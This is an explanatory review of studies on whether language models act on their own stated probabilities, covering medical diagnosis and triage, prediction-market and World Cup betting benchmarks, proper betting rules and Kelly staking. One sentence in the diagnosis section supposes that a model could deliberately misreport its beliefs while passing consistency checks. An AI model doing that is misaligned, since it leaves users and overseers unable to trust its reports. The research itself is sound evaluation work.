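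The models saw the market's probability only when they bet. The market reflects other people's forecasts, so a sensible bettor might revise its own after seeing it. But a partial revision would not change the side of the bet, because any compromise between a forecast of 60% and a market probability of 45% is still above 45%. Learning from the market could therefore explain smaller bets, but not reversed ones. Random variation is a better explanation for some of the reversals. The betting prompt included an instruction to form a new estimate, and where the first forecast was close to the market's, a small difference between the first and second estimates would be enough to change the side of the bet.

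Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without a market. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool, described as reliable, if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more, and give way to the user more, when its confidence is low. The researchers measured only whether confidence and behaviour changed together, on a scale from −1 to 1, without assuming any particular confidence threshold.

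Most scores were positive but well short of 1. In the search experiment, the small model Mistral scored near zero when the researchers used its stated confidence. When a user challenged the models, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. On the GPQA science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17, so it was slightly more likely to abandon answers it was more confident in.

Calibration only weakly predicted consistency. Across the experiments, the average correlation between the two was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Both figures are rough because they come from only seven models. They show that a well-calibrated model can act inconsistently, but not that calibration and consistency are unrelated.

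Consistency also seemed to depend on how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. They report an average of 0.61 when they used how often a model repeated its answer over 100 attempts, and 0.36 when they used stated probabilities. The two measures were about equally well calibrated. But the researchers used repeated answers only in the user-challenge experiment and stated probabilities only for bets and searches, so the difference may come from the tasks.

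### What a choice reveals about the reported belief

Both experiments compare a choice with a stated probability that may not be the model's real belief. Yamin and colleagues designed a test for this in medical diagnosis. If the stated probability is the model's real belief, the model's action should not help anyone predict the outcome once that probability is known.

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses based on how probable it thinks the illness is and how bad each error would be. The details of a patient's case affect the choice only by changing that probability. If the agent assigns two patients the same probability, any difference in how it treats them must be random, so it carries no information about which of them is ill. This holds even if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent's choices do help predict who is ill among patients with the same stated probability,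 that probability cannot be the belief behind those choices.

Yamin and colleagues gave the models a choice between diagnosing the illness, ruling it out and deferring. All of the models failed the test, but the size of the failure varied widely by task. For heart disease, knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 16%. For childhood fever, the average was 2%. On the diabetes task, the reduction was below 1% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, while the much weaker Llama 4 Scout failed by a wide margin. DeepSeek R1 did worst on heart disease, with a reduction of 22%, so a strong model can do well on one task and badly on another. Correcting the probabilities for poor calibration did not remove the problem.

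A model can fail this test while making good choices, because the fault is in the probability it reports. Its decision may use information that the reported probability leaves out, and so may be better than a reader would expect from that probability. This failure differs from the one that Pal and colleagues describe.

A model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would also pass the test, because its actions would add no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also checked whether models became more likely to treat the patient as ill as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task. In six others the evidence was compatible with no change, and in the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, the choices moved in the wrong direction at some point. Even a model that passed both checks could be deliberately misreporting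 its belief.

### Inferring a threshold from choices

If a model's choices follow its stated probabilities, a researcher can work out how bad the model implicitly treats one kind of error as being, relative to the other. A model that acts whenever its stated probability is above t behaves as if a missed event were (1 − t) / t times as bad as a needless action. For the fruit grower's threshold of 0.10, the ratio is 9. Real choices don't switch so sharply at one probability, so researchers usually fit a curve to them and set t to the probability at which the model is equally likely to act or not.

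Smolin and Wilder compared such inferred thresholds with the thresholds they had set in the prompts. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They expressed each threshold in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, they told the model in one prompt to screen any patient with at least a 10% chance of disease. In another, they described a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless screening. In the third, they offered a bet that won 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that maximises its expected score would make the same decision in all three versions.

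The inferred thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three wordings for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison. Qwen3 32B was further off, and the small Gemma 3 4B further still. The weaker models were often more cautious when the choice was a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion, but a user who wants a particular threshold would not get it from the weaker models.

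Smolin and Wilder also fitted a statistical model to decisions in two of the areas and used it to predict decisions in the third, with wording that was not in the fitted data. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable language models, which were more predictable than the others. This is good evidence that one underlying degree of belief, combined with the instructed threshold, explains most of what these models do in simple decisions.

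Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change from one run to the next. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. When a researcher asks for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, some mismatches will therefore occur because the model reached different conclusions in the two, even if it acted sensibly on each.

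Models may not accurately report the thresholds behind their choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the costs implied by the choices of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on the four diagnosis tasks, including a cost for deferring, and then asked the models to describe the costs they would use. All of the models had difficulty giving costs that matched their choices and adopting costs that the researchers specified. Choosing between only two actions, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, is easier because it requires only one threshold.

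### Missed emergencies

In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service built on an OpenAI model, on written descriptions of patients. It failed to recommend going to an emergency department in more than half of the clear emergencies. It advised seeing a doctor within one or two days in some cases of impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

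Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* to find out whether the service had misjudged the danger or had set its threshold too high. The main analysis used 576 descriptions, of which 64 were clear emergencies. It left out another 384 in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. Each case had 16 descriptions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergency descriptions cover only four cases.

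ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The researchers compared it with GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, and with larger models such as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Without instructions about how serious each kind of error was, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the remaining patients.

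Which behaviour is better depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone needlessly. ChatGPT Health missed about 33 emergencies and made about 51 needless referrals. A model with the worst figure in both of the other ranges would miss about 4 emergencies and make about 143 needless referrals. ChatGPT Health would do better than this model if the two errors were equally bad, but it does worse once a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless referral. Few people would say a missed emergency is only three times as bad when the condition could kill the patient within a day.

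Poor judgement of risk does not seem to be the main cause. Yamin and colleagues asked the models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and every model, including GPT-5-mini, ranked patients by risk very well (AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99). When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a larger set of 1,248 descriptions, counting the uncertain cases as emergencies, the share caught rose by roughly 30% and needless referrals increased only slightly.

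A high threshold does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies, however, because decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught more of them with the same number of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have followed one consistent rule. They could not test this because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions. The comparison therefore relies on probabilities from a different system than the one that made the decisions.

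Judged against their own stated probabilities, all the models the researchers tested, including GPT-5-mini, gave missed emergencies more weight than needless referrals. ChatGPT Health appeared to do the opposite. Its undisclosed instructions may explain the difference, or the tested models' stated probabilities may have been too low. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.15 for patients whose true risk is 0.50, and refers everyone above that level. The reported threshold of 0.15 implies that a missed emergency is about six times as bad as a needless referral, but the true threshold of 0.50 gives the two equal weight. Most of the models were poorly calibrated on these cases, so the inferred weights describe how a model's choices relate to its stated probabilities, and not necessarily how it treats patients.

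Yamin and colleagues also tested how closely the models followed instructions about costs, using seven cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. With reasoning turned on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed most of the instructions closely, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the instructions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the most extreme ratios. Stating the threshold directly instead of the costs gave similar results.

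A hospital could instead use an outside rule, like those in the abstention experiments. The researchers propose using a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed to set the rule's threshold. This works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as they rank patients correctly and the relationship between stated and actual risk stays stable.

### Why the studies disagree

The five main studies differ in how they collected the two answers and in what they counted as a consistent choice.

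| Study | How the researchers asked | Standard for a consistent choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Probability and decision in one reply | Best-fitting cut-off | Choices follow estimates, but estimates are too high |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Separate conversations, market odds shown only for the bet | Right side of the market | Frequent contradictions |
| Yamin and colleagues, diagnosis | Separate conversations, same facts | Action adds no information | All fail strictly, strong models usually by little |
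| Smolin and Wilder | Separate prompts, same facts | Instructed threshold | Strongest model close, weaker ones further off |
| Yamin and colleagues, triage | Separate conversations, same facts | Instructed cost ratio | Close for several capable models, too small a response from Claude |

The standard used to judge the choices probably matters most. Barkan and colleagues fitted the cut-off to the data, so a model could pass by consistently using the wrong threshold. The models in RiskEval that answered almost every question despite heavy penalties would pass such a check, since a cut-off near zero describes their behaviour well. They failed because Wang and colleagues calculated the threshold from the penalty. Pal's bets were similarly strict, since the market's probability determined which side was right.

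Asking for both answers together also makes consistency easier. When Pal and colleagues had small models add a confidence level to their first answer, consistency under challenge rose by 0.19 when they measured confidence by repeated answers, but by only 0.01 when they used the probabilities of the generated words. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between models' beliefs and actions in games even when the model had already stated its estimate.

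More capable models usually did better, but only when the prompt made the required rule fairly clear. Smolin and Wilder, and the triage researchers, told the models the threshold or the costs, so the models only had to compare one probability with one number. In Pal's bets, a model had to form a forecast, decide whether to adjust it in light of the market odds, and then bet on whichever side was underpriced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in that experiment, handled the coin perfectly but still often bet against its own forecasts. It is also older than the best models in the other two studies, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the harder task and how much from the older model. Repeating the bets with a newer model, and showing the market odds both when asking for the forecast and when offering the bet, would help to separate the two effects.

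## Forecast accuracy and betting returns on the same events

Pal and colleagues checked which side of a bet each model took, but not how much money the bets would have made. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do calculate the returns, for bets on football matches and prediction markets. Where researchers also score the forecasts, they can compare how well a model predicts with how well it bets.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Buying is worthwhile when the buyer's own probability is higher than the one the price implies.

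### Forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as expert humans. Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Individual experts still have some advantage, since four of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

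The Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result in July 2026. AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026) describes this result in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and reports a change of mind, having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

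Market prices are hard to beat because they combine what many traders know. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compares 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on the market's Brier score by 0.0076, Claude Fable 5 by 0.0039 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.0033. These gains are small but statistically significant. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than the market with both prompts for which the paper gives detailed results.

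In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the founder, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so studies that publish every bet are better evidence.

### Four models at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models' forecasts and bets on each of the tournament's 104 matches. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, used through their consumer apps with web search. About 24 hours before kick-off, each model gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. It then chose an outcome and a stake of up to $100 in virtual money, or declined to bet. Bets were settled at bookmakers' odds, based on the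 score after 90 minutes. Each model got a new $100 for every match, so it could not run out of money, unlike in KellyBench, which tests betting over a whole football season.

The four models made very similar forecasts. They all had the same favourite in 92% of matches, and their probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. No model beat the market's Brier score over the whole tournament, although Claude and Grok came within 0.002 of it. These two scored slightly better than the market on the logarithmic score, and three of the four models had better Brier scores than the market in the knockout rounds. With 104 matches, differences this small are weak evidence of who forecasts better.

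The bets varied much more. In the table, the return is the profit divided by the total amount staked, and the last column is a rough estimate of how much luck typically changes the return. The Brier scores are higher than in earlier examples because they add up the squared errors for three outcomes.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Average stake | Bets against the favourite | Return | Standard error |
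|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $21 | 58% | −18% | 14 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $27 | 36% | +8% | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $84 | 14% | +4% | 9 points |
| Grok | 0.471 | 104 | $61 | 5% | +10% | 8 points |
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.469 | – | – | – | – | – |

The standard errors come from the odds. Suppose a bet wins with probability w and then pays back d dollars for each dollar staked. The standard deviation of its return is

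d × √(w(1 − w)).

On a $1 bet, fair odds for a favourite with a 60% chance would pay back 1 / 0.60 = $1.67. The bookmaker's margin of about 5% reduces this to $1.59, so the payout has a standard deviation of 1.59 × 0.49 = 0.78. Over 104 equal bets, the average return has a standard error of 0.78 / √104, or about 8 percentage points. An outcome with a 30% chance pays back $3.17 and has a standard deviation of 1.45, nearly twice as large. The estimates in the table mix these two kinds of bet in the proportions each model chose. Unequal stakes make the true standard errors somewhat larger.

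The gap between Grok and Claude was 28 points. Its standard error is about 17 points, because Claude's outsiders tended to win when Grok's favourites lost. The gap is less than two standard errors, and this pair was singled out because it was the furthest apart. Chance could explain most, or perhaps all, of the spread in returns.

Grok's profit can also be explained by how unusually well favourites did in this tournament. Those with an implied chance of about 62% won 78% of the time. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%, without any forecasting. Grok backed the favourite in 95% of its bets and earned the same return.

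The models differ in betting style, and luck cannot explain why one bets against the favourite 58% of the time and another 5%. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable and that models did worse the more they did it. The second claim doesn't fit their figures, because GPT-5.5 bet against the favourite more often than Gemini did and had a higher return. Grok's five bets against the favourite also made money.

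Returns are also a poor guide to which model acted best on its beliefs. With a 5% margin, a bet on an outcome with a market probability of 60% is worthwhile only if the bettor's probability is above 63%. Grok's forecasts were so close to the market's that it should probably have skipped many matches, but it bet on all of them. Its stakes correlated at 0.85 with its confidence in the outcome but only 0.13 with its edge, the difference between its probability and the market's. Ding and colleagues liken this to the Kelly rule, but under that rule a bettor stakes nothing without an edge, however likely the outcome.

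Claude skipped 31 matches and staked more on outcomes it rated unlikely but underpriced, which is closer to maximising expected utility, provided its probabilities were right. Small errors in probability are expensive in such bets. If an outsider has a true chance of 20% and the market prices it correctly, a model that puts the chance at 25% would calculate an expected gain of 19% on its stake but actually lose 5% on average. This would count as belief loss, even though the error adds only 0.0025 to the expected squared error for that outcome. Ding and colleagues did not count how many bets were favourable under each model's own forecast, so it is unclear how much of any model's result came from its probabilities and how much from how it used them.

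### Three tests on prediction markets

In Prophet Arena, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025) gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. The models supplied only probabilities, and a fixed rule made the betting decisions. It bet $1 on every contract, choosing Yes or No, whichever was cheaper relative to the model's forecast. The table covers five of the models. An average return of 1 means breaking even.

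| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Grok 4 came second on the Brier score but fourth on returns, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the best calibration but only the third-best Brier score. Some of these differences in rank are noise, since Claude's return has a margin of error of ±0.10. GPT-5's result is more certain. It had a slightly better Brier score than the market but lost about 6 cents per dollar, and the margin of error excludes breaking even.

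The models placed no bets, so this loss cannot come from a model failing to act on its beliefs. The rule had to bet on every contract, even when the forecast was close to the price. If Yes and No each cost 52 cents, a forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 51% still loses about 2% on average. The main confound in Prophet Arena is that the models saw the prices before they forecast. A model can get a good Brier score by staying close to the market price, but its returns depend entirely on where its forecasts differ from that price.

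*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models about 5,100 Polymarket contracts from one week in February 2026, along with news and the offers to buy and sell at that moment. For each contract, a model could either skip it or pick an outcome and state its confidence. The simulation discarded picks with a confidence below 0.6 and staked $10 times the confidence on the others, buying at the prices on offer. MiMo-V2-Flash made 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash made 6.2%. The other five models lost between 9% and 25%.

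Cheng and colleagues measure returns and the share of correct picks, but they do not score the probabilities. Every model's average confidence was between 81% and 87%, while the share of correct picks ranged from 43% to 75%. This overconfidence suggests that much of the loss was belief loss. The betting rule may have added to it, because it based stakes on confidence rather than the difference between confidence and price. The rule would also reject a 20-cent contract that the model gives a 40% chance of paying out, although at that probability the bet would double the stake on average.

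The main confound is that each model bet on different contracts, and a few successful long shots strongly affected the totals. MiMo-V2-Flash's average profit per bet was only 0.02 standard deviations. Even if it had bet on all 5,100 contracts, that average would be less than two standard errors above zero, so neither of the two profitable models clearly had an edge. With base stakes of $1,000 instead of $10, both lost their advantage, because large purchases use up the cheapest offers.

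*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a model could search the web, take notes, and buy or sell. All six lost money, between 16.0% (GLM-4.7) and 30.8% (Grok 4.1 Fast).

Zhang and colleagues measured account values and the share of settled bets that won. An early version of Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate, 52% of the bets it held to the end, but it lost 20% of its money. GLM-4.7 won only 31% and lost less. Without a probability for each trade, these results can't show whether a model misjudged the event or traded badly on a sound estimate.

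The result is hard to generalise for two reasons. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of settled positions were on the weather, so the test mostly measured weather forecasting. The models also sold more than half of their positions before the outcome was known, and each sale cost them the difference between the buying and selling prices, often 2 to 5 cents per contract. In a parallel trial on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves, the same models lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, but they may have risked less, because they made far fewer trades and one model made none.

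### Why an accurate forecaster can lose

In an older design for prediction markets, profit follows directly from accuracy. A program called an automated market maker takes the other side of every trade and raises the price as people buy. Forecasters trade until the price equals their own probability, and their expected profit equals their improvement on the old price, as measured by a proper scoring rule.

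Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead, which match buyers with sellers at prices the traders propose. A trader can buy one contract or a thousand, as long as enough are on offer, so the forecast no longer determines the size of the trade. Gu and colleagues prove that a more accurate forecaster can then lose money by choosing the wrong trade sizes.

If trading is free, a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the price of a single yes/no contract always bets on the right side. But across several contracts, a forecaster can be more accurate than the prices overall and still bet on the wrong side of most of them.

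| | Price | Forecast | True probability | Profit per contract | Contracts under the proper rule | Profit under the proper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First market | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| Each of the other four | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The forecaster's squared errors relative to the true probabilities add up to 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The market's add up to 0.30² + 4 × 0.10² = 0.13, so the forecaster is more accurate. But if the forecaster buys one contract in each market, the expected profit is 0.30 − 4 × 0.10 = −0.10, because with equal bets the four small expected losses add up to more than the one large expected gain.

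Gu and colleagues derive a "proper" betting rule from each proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, the rule is to buy contracts in proportion to the difference between forecast and price. Write s for the stated probability, m for the market price and q for the true probability. The rule buys 2(s − m) contracts, or bets on No if the number is negative. Each contract has an expected profit of q − m, so the total is 2(s − m)(q − m), which is equal to

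[(m − q)² − (s − q)²] + (s − m)².

The bracketed part is the forecaster's accuracy advantage over the market. The last term measures how much the two disagree and is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore has an expected profit, as long as trading costs don't exceed the disagreement term. In the example, the accuracy advantage is 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04 and the disagreement term is 0.30² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.10. They add up to 0.14, which matches the table's 0.18 − 4 × 0.01.

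Other proper scoring rules lead to other betting rules. For the logarithmic score, the position depends on the difference between the logarithms of forecast and price. Gu and colleagues also prove that any betting rule with this guarantee is essentially one of these. The guarantee covers only whether the expected profit is positive. The profit may not be the largest possible, and a run of bad luck can still cause losses.

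The Kelly rule has no such guarantee, because it assumes the forecast is the true probability. Gu and colleagues construct an event with three possible outcomes in which a forecaster who is more accurate than the market loses 28 cents per dollar by following Kelly but would profit by following the Brier-based rule. Kelly divides the gap between the forecast and the market price by that price, so it bets heavily when the two differ on a low-priced outcome, and this forecaster was badly wrong about one.

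The disagreement term also means that a forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market. Suppose the price is 0.50, the forecast 0.90 and the true probability 0.60. The forecast is three times as far from the truth as the price, but buying Yes still earns 0.10 per contract on average because the true probability, like the forecast, is above the price. A profit is therefore weak evidence of accurate forecasting, even when it isn't due to luck.

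Gu and colleagues applied the Brier-based rule to the models' past forecasts, using recorded buying and selling prices. For the five configurations they report in detail, the table splits the returns into the two parts, which may not add up exactly because of rounding. B and C are different prompts.

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
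| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6% | +22.9% | +7.3% |

Even for the three models that beat the market's accuracy, more than half of the return came from disagreement with the market. The same forecasts earned much less under other betting rules. For these three models, putting the money on the largest disagreements with the market returned 22 to 30 percentage points less, and a simplified version of Kelly returned 16 to 24 points less.

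However, these are the top performers, and most of the 18 models lost money. The simulation also assumed that trades don't move the price, which PolyBench shows is unrealistic for large stakes. A live trial with Gemini 3 and real money turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, an 80% return. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The trial was small and short, so it mainly shows that the method can work despite fees and price gaps.

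Two forecasters with the same Brier score can earn different returns even under the same betting rule. Gu and colleagues simulated four forecasters that were all more accurate than the market by the same amount but spread their disagreements with it differently. Their returns under the Brier-based rule ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four were less accurate than the market by the same amount, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

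### What profit measures

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object to ranking forecasters by profit because it mixes accuracy with timing, stake size and willingness to take risks. A model with good probabilities can lose money by trading at bad times, and one that bets large sums on near-certain events can profit without insight. The early version of Grok 4.20 in Prediction Arena shows how much timing matters. Its account was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% within a few hours when several related bets settled against it at once. It ended the test down 20%.

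They instead subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. If the market says 0.60, the forecaster says 0.80 and the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Stake size and the timing of sales don't affect this measure, but it also needs many events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 yes/no forecasts to detect a true advantage of 0.02 reliably, and about 1,400 to detect one of 0.01. The advantages that Gu and colleagues found for the best models are smaller still, so detecting them would take even more forecasts.

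The objection is sound if the aim is to find the best forecaster, but a test of whether a model uses its forecasts well should also measure stake size and timing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the M6 forecasting competition highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

Researchers can measure both forecast accuracy and betting returns if they record a probability with every bet. They can then apply one fixed betting rule to the probabilities and compare the result with the model's actual earnings. The difference is how much the model gained or lost by choosing its own bets. RiskEval used an outside rule in a similar way to measure the value of a model's decisions to abstain. PolyBench and Prediction Arena lack these probabilities. The World Cup data include them, along with every stake, but 104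 matches are too few for a precise answer.

### Errors in the extremes

Yes/no forecasts can also look better than they are, because their scores may not reflect errors about extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tests this with paired questions about simulated worlds from FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. One question might be whether the Romans' treasury will be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. The paired question is how large the treasury will be, which the model answers with five points of a probability distribution. According to the paper's subtitle, more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most".

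Suppose the treasury holds 100 gold at turn 60 and 2,000 at turn 180, and a model was almost certain that it would hold about 200 at turn 180. The model gets a nearly perfect Brier score on whether the treasury would grow, but its estimate of the amount is too low by a factor of ten. A model that makes forecasts like this can have an excellent record on yes/no questions and still badly mislead anyone whose decision depends on the amount.

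A larger study qualifies the claim about capability. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a city simulator, a disease model and FreeCiv. They replayed each situation up to 1,000 times with different random events to compare the forecasts with nearly exact probabilities. Overall, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of 0.86 between forecasting scores and a general index of capability. They also did better on questions about amounts in FreeCiv, though the relationship was weaker.

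The errors in the extremes remained. In FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time on average, when they should do so at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States, so it is not limited to games. They ran most models with as little reasoning as possible, and more reasoning might reduce the error.

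Every model also overestimated the chance of rare events. In the city simulator, the average true probability of these events was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%. The constant forecast has an advantage, because choosing it requires knowing that all the events in the set are rare.

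Such errors hardly affect a Brier score but can be costly in a market. If an event has a probability of 1.5% and a model forecasts 10%, the error adds only 0.007 to the expected Brier score. But a model that acts on its forecast would pay 5 cents for a contract worth 1.5 cents and lose 70% of its stake on average.

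## A season of football betting with a bankroll

The models in the World Cup test got fresh money for every match, but a bettor with a single bankroll has less to stake after each loss, and a big enough loss ends the bettor's season. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the London start-up General Reasoning, tested language models under these conditions by replaying the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football.

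Each model started with £220 and played through 120 matchdays. On each matchday, it received the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It could write and run programs to forecast the results, then bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether there would be more or fewer than 2.5 goals. Afterwards it received the results and player statistics, which it could use to improve its forecasts. The historical data included results from 1993 onwards and player statistics from 2008. A season took 500 to 1,000 actions.

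The goal was to make the bankroll grow as fast as possible over the long run. Models had to place at least one bet per matchday, even if it was only a penny. This rule was meant to make them work on their forecasts instead of sitting out the season.

The models' training data extended past the end of the season, so a model could in principle remember the scores. Grady and colleagues therefore told the models they would lose their bankroll unless they followed a rules-based strategy and ignored intuition. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0 but used its program's forecast instead.

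Each run has two forecasters, the language model and the statistical program it writes. The stakes normally depend on the program's probabilities, which the language model may have good reason to doubt.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a bet pays a profit of r pounds for each pound staked, and the bettor thinks it will win with probability p. The rule that John Kelly published in 1956 is to stake this fraction of the bankroll:

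f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r.

If the result is zero or negative, the bettor should not bet. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. When each stake is a fraction of the bankroll, gains and losses multiply. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the bettor with the highest average logarithm has the fastest growth in the long run. The benchmark's score is based on the same quantity, since it is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll.

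For an even-money bet, r is 1 and the fraction is 2p − 1. A model that gives such a bet a 0.55 chance of winning should stake 10%. If 0.55 is correct, £100 typically grows to about £182 after 120 bets. But if the true chance is 0.48, the expected growth per bet is

0.48 × ln(1.10) + 0.52 × ln(0.90) = −0.0090.

Over 120 bets this adds up to −1.08, and e^(−1.08) is 0.34. With an error of seven percentage points, the bettor typically ends with about £34 of the original £100.

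The same number follows from a general identity. Define the distance between the true probability t and a forecast s as

D(t, s) = t × ln(t / s) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t) / (1 − s)).

For someone who follows Kelly in full at odds with no bookmaker's margin,

growth per bet = D(truth, market) − D(truth, model).

Even odds imply a market probability of 0.50. Using the distance that corresponds to the logarithmic score, the market is 0.0008 from the truth and the model's 0.55 is 0.0098 from it, so the market's distance minus the model's is −0.0090. The bankroll grows only if the model is closer to the truth than the market is by this measure, which is why the forecaster that Gu and colleagues constructed could beat the market on the Brier score and still lose money under Kelly betting.

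A bettor who knew the true chance would stake 4% on the other side, and the logarithm of their bankroll would grow by 0.0008 per bet. The model's regret on this log scale is therefore 0.0098, exactly the distance between its probability and the true one. All of this regret is belief loss, because the model staked the right amount for the probability it gave.

### Why careful bettors stake less

Using estimates instead of true probabilities in the Kelly formula leads to overbetting, which increases risk and lowers returns (Metel, 2017, *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*). The usual remedy is "fractional Kelly", staking a fixed fraction of the amount the formula gives. The table shows what £100 typically becomes after 120 even-money bets when the model's estimated probability of winning each bet is 0.55.

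| Stake | True chance 0.48 | True chance 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (full Kelly) | £34 | £89 |
| 5% (half Kelly) | £68 | £109 |
| 2.5% (quarter Kelly) | £85 | £109 |

In the last column, the bettor picks the right side but still loses money at full Kelly, because a true chance of 0.52 justifies a stake of only 4%. Smaller stakes make this bettor a profit. In the middle column, smaller stakes only slow the losses, because the bet is bad at any size.

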